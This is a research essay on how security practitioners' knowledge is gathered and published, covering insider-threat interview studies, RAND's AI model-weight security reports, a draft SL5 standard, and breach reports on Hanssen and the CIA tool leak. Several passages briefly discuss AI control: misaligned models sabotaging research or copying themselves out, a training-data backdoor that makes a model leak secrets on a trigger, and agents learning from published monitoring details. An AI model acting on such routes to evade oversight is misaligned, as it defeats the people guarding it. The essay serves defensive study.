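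In most published interview studies in security, the questions are broader than these, and so are the answers. For *Managing insider risk ‘entities’ as the route to security convergence* (2025), a study focused on the United Kingdom, Kennedy interviewed fourteen practitioners with 5 to 45 years' experience of personnel security. All fourteen said organisations generally manage insider risk badly, and many said this was because employers had never assessed the risk. One participant thought organisations assume their checks on new recruits cover it.

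Eleven of the fourteen participants said that other departments do not cooperate well with security. Participants singled out human resources (HR), whose disciplinary cases often never reach the security team, even though HR tends to see early signs of trouble first. Security teams also treat everything they do as secret. All the participants thought security staff would probably not be the first to notice an insider, and several named colleagues and line managers instead.

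Five of Kennedy's participants also worried about the profession's vocabulary, a complaint that had not come up in the literature. One called "insider threat" a hostile term to use with staff, and some preferred to present the work as looking after employees' welfare. All fourteen participants agreed that an AI system could itself become an insider, which published work had already warned about.

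These results are somewhat weaker than their unanimity suggests. People who work in personnel security could be expected to say that employers neglect it, and the study did not set out to hear HR's side. The participants' agreement about AI is a prediction, not a description of cases they had handled. The remark about disciplinary cases is more useful because a researcher can check whether it is true at a particular company.

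Makienko interviewed eight practitioners to learn whether they agree with academics about what works against malicious insiders. Four worked for security providers and four for other organisations, including a bank or similar firm. They gave their opinions on eight security controls, including access management, monitoring and vetting new staff. Makienko concluded that practitioners and academics largely agree. However, the controls came from the literature, so the interviewees were mostly reacting to the academics' own categories, and some agreement was to be expected.

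The most interesting answers went beyond the list. One interviewee said that in many organisations approval can be taken for granted, because approvers trust the person asking or do not understand the request. Barrett and his co-authors at Google warned of the same weakness, and this interviewee had seen it elsewhere. All the interviewees also stressed that a supportive employer gives its staff less reason to do harm, a point Makienko had not found in the research literature. Much of this came out at the end, when Makienko asked whether they had anything to add.

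In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic came closer to daily practice. They studied security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's network and decide which of its many automatic alarms deserve attention. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues had found that staff on these teams did not consider false positives, alarms with no attack behind them, a serious problem, although researchers generally assumed they were.

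Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. They then interviewed 21 people in seven centres, for about an hour each, and found that the term "false positive" covered two things. In a *false alarm*, the tool is wrong. In a *benign trigger*, the tool has correctly detected something that the organisation has a good reason to allow, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. Most of what outsiders counted as false positives were benign triggers.

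This would have been hard to discover with a survey, because the survey's wording was part of the confusion. The finding also explains why an analyst needs to know her employer so well. To dismiss the Java alarm, she has to know that the old system exists and that someone decided to keep it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) have since checked the point against records in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, collecting 115 million alerts from one centre over four years. According to Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Yang, Chen and colleagues also attribute most alarms to benign triggers. When records match what interviewees said, there is much less reason to worry that the interviewees were mistaken or being polite.

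### Watching the work

Few companies will give researchers four years of alerts, but some will let a researcher watch their analysts work. Sundaramurthy and colleagues took an anthropological approach to security operations centres, studying them from inside their everyday life. According to a summary by Alahmadi and colleagues, this fieldwork covered three centres at educational institutions and recorded which tools analysts used, how work passed between them and how teams came together to resolve an incident. Sundaramurthy and colleagues also produced a model of analyst burnout, which they traced to management problems such as how managers assess performance.

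Some security operations centres judge analysts by how many tickets (records of individual alarms or tasks) they close. This gives analysts a reason to dismiss doubtful alarms quickly, even if the official procedure is to investigate them. An analyst may well not mention this in an interview her manager arranged, but a researcher who spends weeks beside her can see which alarms she closes and how long she looks at each one.

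Fieldwork is slow, though, and analysts who know someone is watching may work more carefully than usual. A researcher could also sit with an insider-threat team for months without seeing a serious case. It therefore makes sense to observe frequent work, such as approving access requests or sorting alarms, and to use the critical decision method for rare events.

### Finding people who can talk

All of this depends on getting access. Kotulic and Clark designed a study of how firms manage security risk, but too few firms would take part, so they published an account of the failure instead, *Why there aren't more information security research studies* (2004).

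Makienko ran into the same reluctance with individuals. Some candidates refused to take part even after an acquaintance had recommended them, mainly because they feared that what they said would be disclosed. Others would answer a few questions if Makienko did not record, quote or mention them. Makienko could not use those conversations as evidence in the thesis, but they helped in exploring the subject. A researcher can also use such off-the-record conversations to work out what to ask the next person.

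Non-disclosure agreements are a large part of the problem. Most of Makienko's interviewees considered them useful mainly for taking legal action after a breach, and one said they were effective only with honest people. Those are the people researchers want to interview, so the agreements still hinder research. Makienko asked interviewees to speak for themselves and not for their employers, which makes clear whose opinions they are giving but does not release them from a contract. A researcher can reduce the risk of a breach by asking how a kind of safeguard tends to fail instead of how it failed at a named company, and by letting interviewees remove passages before publication.

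The alternative is to get the employer's permission. Alahmadi and colleagues approached senior managers, who passed the survey to their staff and helped arrange the interviews. The researchers thought this approval made analysts more trusting, and considered it more important than a random sample. Going through managers also gave employers some influence over the research. Some organisations asked to see the survey questions first. One had several staff interviewed together, and few analysts will describe a forbidden shortcut in front of their colleagues.

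Consent matters more when a manager has made the introduction, since staff may feel unable to refuse. Interviewees in the study signed a form after receiving a sheet that explained the study's purpose, how the researchers would handle and anonymise the data, and how to withdraw. Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small profession. Alahmadi and colleagues print each interviewee's job title, along with the size, sector and country of each centre. Readers need these details to judge the sample, but a colleague might be able to use them to work out who said what.

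Researchers without a senior contact usually rely on *snowball sampling*, in which each interviewee suggests others, as Kennedy and Makienko both did. Often only a friend's recommendation will persuade a cautious person to talk, but friends also tend to have similar training and opinions. Klein and MacGregor warn that an organisation may not put forward its most skilled people, because they are often too busy or dislike talking about their work, and because employers may take rank or years of service as proof of skill.

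The number of interviews needed depends on their purpose. Brown and colleagues cite guidelines that call for interviewing at least three to five experts to identify how they think about a task. Another common test is *saturation*, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. Alahmadi and colleagues heard very little new after their thirteenth interview and nothing new after their nineteenth.

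Saturation can mislead if the interviewees resemble each other, and it says little about unusual knowledge. Suppose that one practitioner in ten knows a certain way around a safeguard, and would mention it if asked. If a researcher picks *n* practitioners at random, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is

1 − 0.9^*n*

If one in ten practitioners has had a given experience, the chance that at least one interviewee has had it is 57% with Makienko's eight interviews, 77% with Kennedy's fourteen, and 89% with Alahmadi and colleagues' 21. It would be about 97% with 32, the number that the research institute RAND held for one project. These figures are optimistic for a snowball sample, because fourteen people who know each other probably have less varied experience than fourteen strangers.

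None of these samples can show how common a practice is. If eleven of Kennedy's fourteen participants complain about other departments, that does not mean about 80% of practitioners would. However, a single well-documented case is enough to show a researcher that a safeguard can fail in a certain way.

### Whether experts can explain what they do

A sceptic could doubt even an honest practitioner's explanations. People may act for reasons they are unaware of, then offer a plausible story when asked. If so, careful questioning might only produce a more detailed story.

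Moosmann and colleagues tested something close to this by showing twelve full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases based on real alarms from that centre. One set of alarms came from the organisation's routine scan of its own network for weaknesses. For each case, the analysts judged whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words. They were right 83% of the time (about 60 of 72 decisions), but only 39% of their explanations (about 28) gave the actual cause of the alarm.

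So the analysts were often right without being able to explain correctly why. Neither their expertise nor their confidence predicted how accurate their explanations were, so interviewing only senior people is unlikely to avoid the problem. Some analysts complained of missing information even though they had the tools to find it.

The experiment does not quite show that the analysts misreported their own reasoning. Moosmann and colleagues compared each explanation with the cause of the alarm, not with the analyst's actual reasoning. An analyst who guessed and wrote down her guess would have accurately reported a mistaken belief. With only two possible answers, guessing would also produce a fair number of correct decisions. The analysts wrote their explanations without an interviewer to ask what they had noticed, so the result applies more to simply asking "why?" than to the critical decision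 method.

The method's supporters accept part of the objection. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly hard to identify the cues behind fast decisions, because people were less conscious of them. They had more success when people had had time to deliberate. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that experts may forget, or even invent knowledge to justify what they did. They reply that cognitive task analysis is meant to establish how the expert dealt with an event, not exactly what happened. That may be enough for a psychologist, but a security researcher needs to know whether the alert was really turned off.

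The best evidence for the method comes from training. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of twenty studies in which courses based on cognitive task analysis had an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee would do better than about 81% of the comparison group. The courses probably wouldn't work so well if experts had invented their accounts of what they do. But much of this success has been in fields such as medicine and aviation, where an instructor can soon see whether a trainee has learned the skill. An investigator who wrongly clears a colleague may never find out, so she and her trainees would have little chance to correct a false belief about which signs reveal guilt.

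On this evidence, researchers can put reasonable trust in a practitioner's account of what she did and saw, especially if records support it, but should treat her account of why it worked as a hypothesis. Being wrong about the reason matters little to most employers if the practice works. It matters more in AI control, where researchers want to apply practices developed for people to AI agents. Suppose a team believes its approval rule works because reviewers spot malicious requests, when it actually works because staff are afraid to submit them. The rule would look equally good in an interview, but it might do very little against an agent without that fear.

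## Three projects that put practitioners' knowledge into print

An interviewer can do little when two practitioners contradict each other, or when one bases her answer on an attack she is not allowed to describe. Anyone turning many practitioners' opinions into published guidance has to decide how to handle such cases. Three projects have taken quite different approaches: a study of AI companies' security by the research institute RAND, an article on insider defences in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, and a draft security standard for AI companies.

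### How RAND weighed what experts told it

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes what it would take to stop thieves from copying the weights of the most advanced AI models. The researchers interviewed 32 people: eight senior security staff at leading AI companies, six people in other senior posts at those companies, six government information security specialists, six prominent figures in the security industry, four independent AI experts who had once worked at a leading AI organisation, and only two specialists in insider threats.

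The researchers used the interviews and the literature to compile a list of *attack vectors*, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. The list ranges from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The researchers looked for a real case of each suggested attack, and one documented case was enough to include it. They also included attacks that were still new, several of them specific to AI, if most of the experts who commented thought them likely.

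RAND also included attacks with no public evidence if multiple experts testified that they had happened but that the evidence was not public. A small number of advanced attacks used by states met this standard. The final list had 38 entries.

This rule gives readers some benefit from secret knowledge without anyone revealing the details, but the experts may not be independent. Two officials who had read the same classified report would count as two witnesses, and readers can't tell whether this happened. Outsiders could examine the DES tables, but they have nothing to examine when an expert says that some state has used a certain method. Where RAND had no direct evidence, it described a comparable case instead, which makes the attack plausible but does not show that anyone has carried it out.

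The experts also judged how feasible each attack would be for five categories of attacker, ranging from roughly one person with several days and $1,000 to a state operation comparable to a thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. The target is usually an average technology company with only basic security. Bribing an employee or otherwise winning their cooperation, for example, scored 1 for the two weakest categories, 4 for criminal syndicates and standard state operations, and 5 for the top priorities of the most capable states.

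RAND collected these scores in rounds. Experts first gave estimates, then saw the tentative results and objected to those they thought wrong, and finally argued about them in person at workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the published scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not averages. The researchers used their judgement to set them, so another team could have arrived at somewhat different numbers from the same conversations.

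RAND disregarded an expert's claim that an attack was infeasible for a certain category of attacker if attackers in that category had carried it out several times. This is sensible, but in practice public evidence mostly corrects experts who underestimate attackers. It can't refute a claim that a state is capable of an attack, since the successful attempts may all be secret. Together with the rule for attacks without public evidence, this pushes the results toward a longer list and higher scores. RAND has a good reason to accept that bias. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a study limited to public cases would underestimate the danger.

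The scores matter because they largely decide what RAND recommends. The report defines five security levels, one for each category of attacker, and a level should include defences against any attack that scores above 1 for the matching category. An attack can therefore drop out of a level even if it has, say, a 15% chance of success. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

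1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%

RAND warns that many attempts add up in this way, and it adjusted the levels after further consultation. The cut-off still depends on a score for a single attempt.

### Where the experts split

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords or exploiting faults in software, and about what weaker attackers can do. Their opinions varied much more about break-ins, compromised suppliers, recruited employees and other attacks that academics seldom study or that few attackers use. They differed particularly over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its electromagnetic emissions. They also differed over which attackers have a large supply of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. Most agreed that nobody could be sure how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Concern about insiders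 was "an emerging point of consensus".

One explanation for this pattern is that the experts did not all know the same things. RAND notes that even some senior security experts are unfamiliar with certain tools, especially those of well-funded states, or assume they are infeasible. If so, a middle position is a poor way to settle the matter. Suppose six officials know an attack works and twenty other experts guess that it does not. The combined score will be too low, and readers will mistake it for moderate doubt. But the officials may instead overrate an attack because their job is to worry about it. Readers cannot tell which is true from the published scores, which are not broken down by the experts' backgrounds.

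In one case, RAND simply printed the disagreement. Its third security level calls for honeypots, decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert if anyone opens it. RAND adds in the same entry that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective. It doesn't report what the doubters had seen happen to honeypots in practice, which would be more useful to an AI control researcher than knowing that experts disagree.

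RAND's questions help to explain the omission. An appendix lists those used in initial interviews, though RAND's researchers varied the wording and chose questions to suit each expert's knowledge. They asked which attacks AI companies underrate, which safeguards should have priority, and what the expert would advocate most after weighing the costs. They also asked for publicly available examples of the more controversial attacks, a way to get evidence that experts are free to share. In later questions, they asked for comments on disputed suggestions from earlier interviews and for the names of other people to approach.

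None of the listed questions is about a safeguard the interviewee had run, or a time when it failed. The critical decision method starts from such an incident. Interviewees may well have described incidents like this anyway, since the researchers followed up on their answers. But RAND designed the questions to collect threats and recommendations, and these make up most of the report. It is a thorough inventory of what well-informed people think an AI company should do, but it contains much less about how the recommended safeguards work once a company has them.

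### A second study that recorded people's backgrounds

RAND has since repeated the exercise for a target that is harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make AI models better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can give part of it away in a short conversation. Twenty experts contributed to a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely on their own schedules. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. Publication came fourteen months after the workshop, a long time in AI, in July 2026.

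Experts gave yes-or-no ratings on whether each attack was feasible and whether safeguards could counter it, and the researchers converted the totals into scores on a five-point scale. They compared the feasibility and safeguard scores to calculate a "gap score", which indicated whether a security level was too weak or stricter than necessary. Another team could reproduce this method more easily than a centre of mass. But a yes-or-no answer does not record how sure each expert was. Seven experts out of ten may say yes because each is certain, or because each thinks the attack is slightly more likely than not to work.

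The researchers also labelled their notes and transcripts with a fixed set of codes. Some codes recorded the speaker's role, and another, "personal interest", marked places where a participant's background or motivation seemed to drive how much importance they gave an issue. This is at least a practical way to track the self-interest that Spinardi warned about.

The study recorded people's roles, which made its most informative disagreement visible. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical measures, such as facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, were necessary or worth their cost. Experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against state attackers. The intelligence experts may know of attacks the others have never encountered, or they may have worked in shielded rooms for so long that they no longer question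 the need for them. The study had only twenty participants, so both groups must have been small, but a researcher who wants to pursue the question now knows which kinds of experts to ask.

The experts argued differently about measures that would seriously disrupt research. Neither side generally denied that strict security was needed or that it would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. Better evidence about attacks would not settle that, because the answer depends on how much an organisation values what it is protecting.

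The new list has 44 attack vectors, 38 of them inherited from the earlier study. One of the six additions reflects a worry among security staff at leading AI companies, which the researchers heard about in discussions with experts. The staff fear that someone could tamper with a model's training data so that the model later leaks company secrets when a certain trigger appears. The example given is a laboratory experiment, not a real incident, so the entry is better evidence of what these staff fear than of what has happened to them. It is still useful because an outsider would have had difficulty learning about this fear from the companies' public documents.

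### Two organisations that had not compared notes

While RAND mostly asked experts what AI companies ought to do, the article in *Communications of the ACM* describes defences against insiders that one large global IT company and one large security organisation in the US Department of Defense had already used. The two organisations had never talked to each other about their methods. The article grew out of discussions at the Forum on Cyber Resilience, a US National Academies group of people from industry, universities and government, and particularly out of a panel in July 2019.

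The methods were strikingly similar. A defence organisation can require security clearances, and its staff face criminal penalties for disclosing secrets. A company has fewer such powers, and its employees tolerate fewer restrictions. Yet both used people to do much of what security software does, such as watching activity, keeping records and requiring more than one party for a sensitive task.

Agreement between two organisations is better evidence when they have little else in common. Two banks may share a procedure because one copied the other or because both had to satisfy the same regulator. A technology company and a military organisation have fewer such reasons to agree, so a practice they share is more likely to address a problem they both have. That practice also cannot depend entirely on security clearances or on the culture of a software company.

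However, organisations can be connected without having discussed their practices with each other. People move between government and technology companies, and both sides could have learned least privilege from the same textbooks. The article also does not count the practices that only one of the two used. If half of all large organisations followed each procedure on a list of forty merely out of custom, two unconnected organisations would share about a quarter of them, or ten, by chance.

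Agreement between the two organisations also doesn't show that their practices work. The article gives no figures for how many malicious insiders either one caught or missed, and it notes that major insider attacks seldom come to light. Two security teams could therefore follow the same useless procedure for years without finding out.

Two cases are enough to show that a practice exists and to publish details that outsiders would not have thought to ask about. For example, managers in both government and industry suggested that people who monitor others stay alert if they spend only about a third of their time monitoring. This figure comes from informal conversations and may be wrong, but researchers can now test it.

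The same forum met again on 20 and 21 April 2026, this time to identify research priorities for securing AI. The agenda, National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), includes a session on adapting established principles such as audit and least privilege to AI systems, and one of the article's authors is on the panel. Another session covers the identity, access and containment of AI agents. None of the seven sessions is specifically about insider threats, although the 2019 discussion would seem most relevant to agents with broad access.

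### A standard that lists its open questions

The third project, the SL5 Task Force, builds directly on RAND's work. Security Level 5, or SL5, is RAND's highest level and is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo led the original RAND study and has since proposed, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a national effort to reach that level. The task force, a non-profit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, is working out what reaching SL5 would require in practice.

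The project seems to have grown quickly. The SL5 Task Force's introductory page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives a total of about 50 participants. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical track of 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. A separate track of senior figures from industry and government gave strategic advice. After nine months of workshops and research, the task force released version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and is written as additions to a NIST catalogue of security controls.

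Members of the technical track both developed the requirements and looked for faults in them. Many would have to work under these requirements, so they can tell when a rule would make research impossible. They also have a reason to prefer rules that their employers can afford. The task force says it tries to account for competitive pressure, but a reader cannot tell which requirements are milder as a result.

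Nineteen contributors appear by name so far, including Jason Clinton (Anthropic's deputy head of security), Dane Stuckey (who runs security at OpenAI) and Rob Joyce (a former cybersecurity director at the NSA). According to the draft, a contributor does not necessarily endorse everything in it. Three contributors (Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables) are also among the experts whom RAND thanked in 2024, so any agreement between the standard and RAND partly reflects the views of the same people.

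Where RAND blended conflicting opinions into a score, Thiergart and colleagues publish the questions they could not settle, and attribute the uncertainty to "conflicting expert perspectives or limited access to relevant information". Three of these questions affect the whole design: whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in the data a model takes in, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state attacker. An appendix adds narrower questions, such as whether it means much for a company to certify its own building as secure.

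How to answer these questions depends on which explanation applies. If experts disagree, a researcher can interview both sides and look for the experience behind each view. If the people who know the answer may not share it, more interviews will achieve little. The draft does not say which explanation applies to staff vetting or to the encrypted links. The question about malicious content seems to fit neither, because the draft calls detection an open research problem, so probably nobody has the answer yet.

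The standard is closer to AI control than the other two projects. It warns that misaligned models may sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, and calls this "a distinct form of insider threat". Its main use case is a company that has almost fully automated its AI research, where such models would do much of the work. Yet version 0.1 contains no measures aimed specifically at them. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states largely cover this threat too, and that later versions will probably address it more directly.

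The reply is partly convincing. A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building slows down a model as well as a spy, but checking a job candidate's references doesn't help against a model. A first draft about construction and hardware may also reasonably leave software safeguards for later. The delay is still unfortunate for AI control researchers, because the task force already has a hundred specialists it could ask how they would supervise such an insider.

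### How much to publish

In its introduction, RAND gives both sides of the dispute over publishing. AI companies hold information they cannot responsibly share, so RAND accepts that they will develop their own security plans. But if nobody outside a company sees its plans, one security team's peculiar views could have consequences far beyond that company.

Publication also makes mistakes easier to find. An expert who thinks that RAND overrated bribery can point to the score and explain why. Thiergart and colleagues say that new evidence may change their requirements. By contrast, the White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics. Independent researchers therefore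 cannot check whether the framework is sound.

The case for secrecy is strongest where a safeguard works only if the people it monitors do not understand it. RAND's fourth level calls for several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see or find documentation for. A related problem in the insider-defences article is that daily reports reminding staff which actions look suspicious also teach a dishonest employee what to avoid. AI agents make this problem more serious, because they can search published material and developers may train later models on it.

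But people can know that a safeguard exists without knowing how it works. At its third security level, RAND wants companies to tell employees that access to the weights is monitored, because knowing this may deter them. The same distinction would work fairly well for publication. Researchers mainly need to know what kinds of safeguards companies use and how those safeguards tend to fail. An attacker gains most from knowing a particular company's settings, such as the number of files that triggers an alarm, and the company can change that number if it leaks.

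Some general knowledge is dangerous too, like the design rules for DES that IBM kept secret. A good account of how approvers come to approve requests without checking them could help an attacker at any company that relies on approvals. RAND evidently judged that defenders gain more from such information. To show how accessible some attacks are, it told readers that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. This was probably the right decision, since thieves could already buy the cable. Printing instructions for an attack that only one state had discovered would be much harder to justify.

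In practice, the projects were often more careful about people and organisations than about techniques:

| Project | Whom readers can identify | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 18 experts who agreed to appear by name | Who said what; the evidence for attacks that only experts knew about |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | No participants, only how many had each kind of expertise | Who said what |
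| Insider-defences article | The 2019 panellists, whom it thanks by name | The names of the two organisations |
| Thiergart and colleagues | 19 contributors so far | Who disagreed with whom; how to monitor staff and when to act, which a separate document covers |

These compromises make it easier to recruit practitioners, whose employers might otherwise object. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues went furthest. They held the workshop under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, and they deleted the recordings after checking the transcripts. As a result, readers cannot tell whether a claim comes from someone who ran a safeguard for ten years or someone who has only read about it. Reporting a speaker's professional background without a name recovers much of that information. But a background can still identify someone in a small group, such as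 the only specialist in radio attacks listed in the study's table of expertise.

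## What breach reports reveal and leave out

Practitioners who give interviews or advise on a standard choose what to disclose, but investigators of a serious breach can often demand documents and logs. To explain why the rules didn't prevent the breach, they must compare the written rules with what people did. Their account, a *breach report*, can describe routines that no policy mentions and that staff might never have thought to tell an interviewer about.

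Researchers looking for these routines can ask what the rule required, what people did in practice, why the two differed, and what changed afterwards. The reasons for the difference tend to contain most of the operational knowledge. What changed afterwards is a check on those reasons, because if an organisation removes the supposed cause and the same failure recurs, it probably misjudged the cause. Finding out whether the failure recurred often takes a second document, written years later.

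### An audit function that nobody used

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to the Soviet Union in 1979. He stopped and restarted twice before the FBI arrested him in February 2001. By then he had exposed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, and the Soviet authorities had executed at least three of them. In *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating*, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2003) examined how the FBI, part of the same department, had failed to notice his spying. Its team read through more than 368,000 pages of material, held over 200 interviews and questioned Hanssen at length.

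The FBI kept classified case documents in a system called Automated Case Support (ACS). Justice Department regulations required an audit function, and ACS had one. Staff were also supposed to open only the files they needed for their work.

In practice, the FBI looked at the audit records only after someone had alleged wrongdoing. Hanssen ran thousands of searches that had nothing to do with his job. He regularly looked up his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians, to check whether anyone was investigating him. In 1999 he came across the FBI's search for a mole. The mole later turned out to be Hanssen, but investigators then suspected a CIA officer. If a researcher had asked that year whether ACS could audit its users, the FBI could truthfully have said yes without mentioning that it reviewed the records only after an allegation.

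The inspectors attribute the difference mainly to an FBI security programme "based on trust", in which managers assumed that employees would remain loyal throughout their careers. This is convincing as a description but too general to be much use to another organisation. The inspectors also give narrower reasons. Management had not given security enough resources, many employees did not know how to restrict access to a sensitive case, and headquarters staff could easily override existing restrictions.

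Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and that having to disclose his finances would have deterred him most. The FBI never asked him to disclose them, and he deposited thousands of dollars of Soviet cash in an account under his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. Researchers rarely get to hear from a spy which security control he feared. But Hanssen was cooperating under a plea agreement, and the inspectors did not believe everything he said. For example, he claimed to have stopped in 1991 out of guilt, but they pointed out that the Soviet Union was collapsing and that he knew of a new hunt for moles.

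The inspectors also found an unwritten security practice that a researcher could not have learned about from FBI policy. After Hanssen revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was questioning, his colleagues concluded that they could not trust him with highly sensitive material and informally tried to keep it from him. Someone told a supervisor about the breach, but nobody documented it, so his file gave no sign of a problem and his official access hardly changed.

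### What changed, and what did not

By 2003 the FBI had an audit programme for ACS, but it relied on the agents in charge of each case instead of an independent reviewer, and it did not alert them when an unauthorised search was happening. The FBI declined to improve the system's security further because it expected the first part of a replacement that December. It abandoned the replacement in January 2005, according to *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2007). The inspectors thought that the FBI had made considerable progress in securing ACS, but the FBI had classified the details of its new monitoring, so outsiders cannot tell how good it was.

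They can learn more from another case in the same document. In November 2004 an analyst at an FBI centre in New Jersey walked past the desk of a colleague, Leandro Aragoncillo, and saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted in the results of an ACS search. Aragoncillo's group worked on terrorism, and he had just visited family in the Philippines. She reported it the same day to the centre's security officer, who noted that people had become more cautious since Hanssen.

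The security officer doubted that there was a problem because Aragoncillo's screen faced the room, and he thought someone doing anything improper would not do it so publicly. He promised to monitor the situation but, as he told the inspectors, never considered checking the ACS audit records. Four months later he helped report Aragoncillo's involvement in a friend's immigration case, and still did not connect the two matters. The FBI did not audit Aragoncillo's searches until July 2005. According to the criminal complaint, he had downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents, 37 of them classified, and sent them to current and former Philippine officials.

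This is probably the closest a researcher will get to a test of the 2003 explanation. If the main problem had been that employees did not notice or report suspicious behaviour, the new training should have solved it, and the analyst did notice and report. The failure came afterwards, when the person who received the warning had to decide whether it justified looking at the log. That step does not depend on the suspect being human. Someone reviewing an alert about an AI agent could dismiss it for much the same reason, that the agent was doing the odd thing in plain view.

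### Rules with gaps and rules people misread

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained hacking tools from the CIA, which had not known they were missing. An internal CIA task force concluded in its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) that an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes of data, and possibly as much as 34 terabytes, in the spring of 2016. The employee took the data from a network on which CIA staff developed the tools.

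The development network complied with all of the CIA's requirements, and the agency had certified and accredited it. But those requirements did not include monitoring what users did, although the CIA did monitor its main office network. Users of the development network shared administrators' passwords and could see old data indefinitely, and the network had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives. The task force blamed pressure to build cyber weapons quickly and a custom of letting the owners of such "mission systems" decide how, or whether, to police themselves.

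The breach exposed a gap in the rules, which did not require monitoring. A reader looking only for broken rules would have missed this, and asking staff whether they comply is less likely to reveal a gap than a violation.

The missing safeguard also limited what the investigators could find out. The upper estimate of the loss is nearly 190 times the lower one, because nobody had kept the records that would have settled the question. The FBI had the same problem in 1986, after the arrest of two KGB officers who were secretly working for it. Document controls were so poor that a task force could not establish who in the FBI had had access to their cases, so it investigated nobody. It reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although Hanssen had betrayed both men. In general, breach reports are least informative about the organisations with the weakest safeguards, so a finding of "no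 evidence" from such an organisation is nearly worthless.

The Air Force's inspector general found a third kind of problem after Jack Teixeira, a young airman at a National Guard base in Massachusetts, allegedly disclosed classified documents. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, people in his unit knew that he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, though there was no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing it. Staff were supposed to read only what their work required. But definitions of this "need to know" varied, and people confused it with having access to a classified system, so an airman with a valid login could seem entitled to read whatever he could open. Guidance on how to report a security incident was also inconsistent, and the night shift had too little supervision.

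After the breach, the Air Force relieved the wing's commander, took action against fifteen people in all and reassigned the intelligence group's mission. It also listed reforms, such as better training and stricter enforcement of need to know, but its statements show only that it introduced them. The FBI's experience after Hanssen suggests that it takes years to learn whether staff follow such reforms. The punishments may also make the next inquiry harder, because witnesses who have seen colleagues lose their posts for failing to act on a suspicion have a reason not to mention their own.

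### What reaches the public

The inspectors' full report on Hanssen is 674 pages long and classified Top Secret. They also wrote a 383-page version classified Secret and a 31-page public summary. The FBI reviewed all three for accuracy and classification before publication. The information that remained secret was mainly about the FBI's sources and counterintelligence work. In 2007, the monitoring then in use at the FBI was also secret. A researcher can therefore learn much more from such summaries about the safeguards that failed than about the ones that replaced them.

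The CIA task force wrote its report for internal use, which may explain why the report called the unit's daily security practices "woefully lax". Part of it became public through a court case about the stolen tools. Sen. Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department after it was introduced as evidence, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The excerpt leaves out many of the report's pages.

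For a few years, the Cyber Safety Review Board publicly investigated breaches at companies. President Biden created the board, a group of government and private experts, and loosely modelled it on the agency that investigates transport accidents. Its best-known inquiry examined how Chinese hackers stole tens of thousands of emails from senior US officials' Microsoft accounts in 2023. The board reported in March 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable, and criticised Microsoft's security culture. Greene (2025) writes in *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that the board uncovered significant, previously undisclosed errors, and that Microsoft's chief executive responded by ordering staff to choose security over any competing priority.

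Greene helped design the board and later sat on it, so he could be expected to think well of it. A chief executive's order is also only evidence of what a company intends, not of what its engineers do. But Greene is frank about the board's weaknesses. It could not compel anyone to cooperate, so it depended on Microsoft's willingness to do so. Many people also saw it as part of CISA, which helps companies during an attack. While the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecommunications companies, some companies feared that whatever they told CISA would reach the board. Greene says they were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with agencies that conduct criminal investigations.

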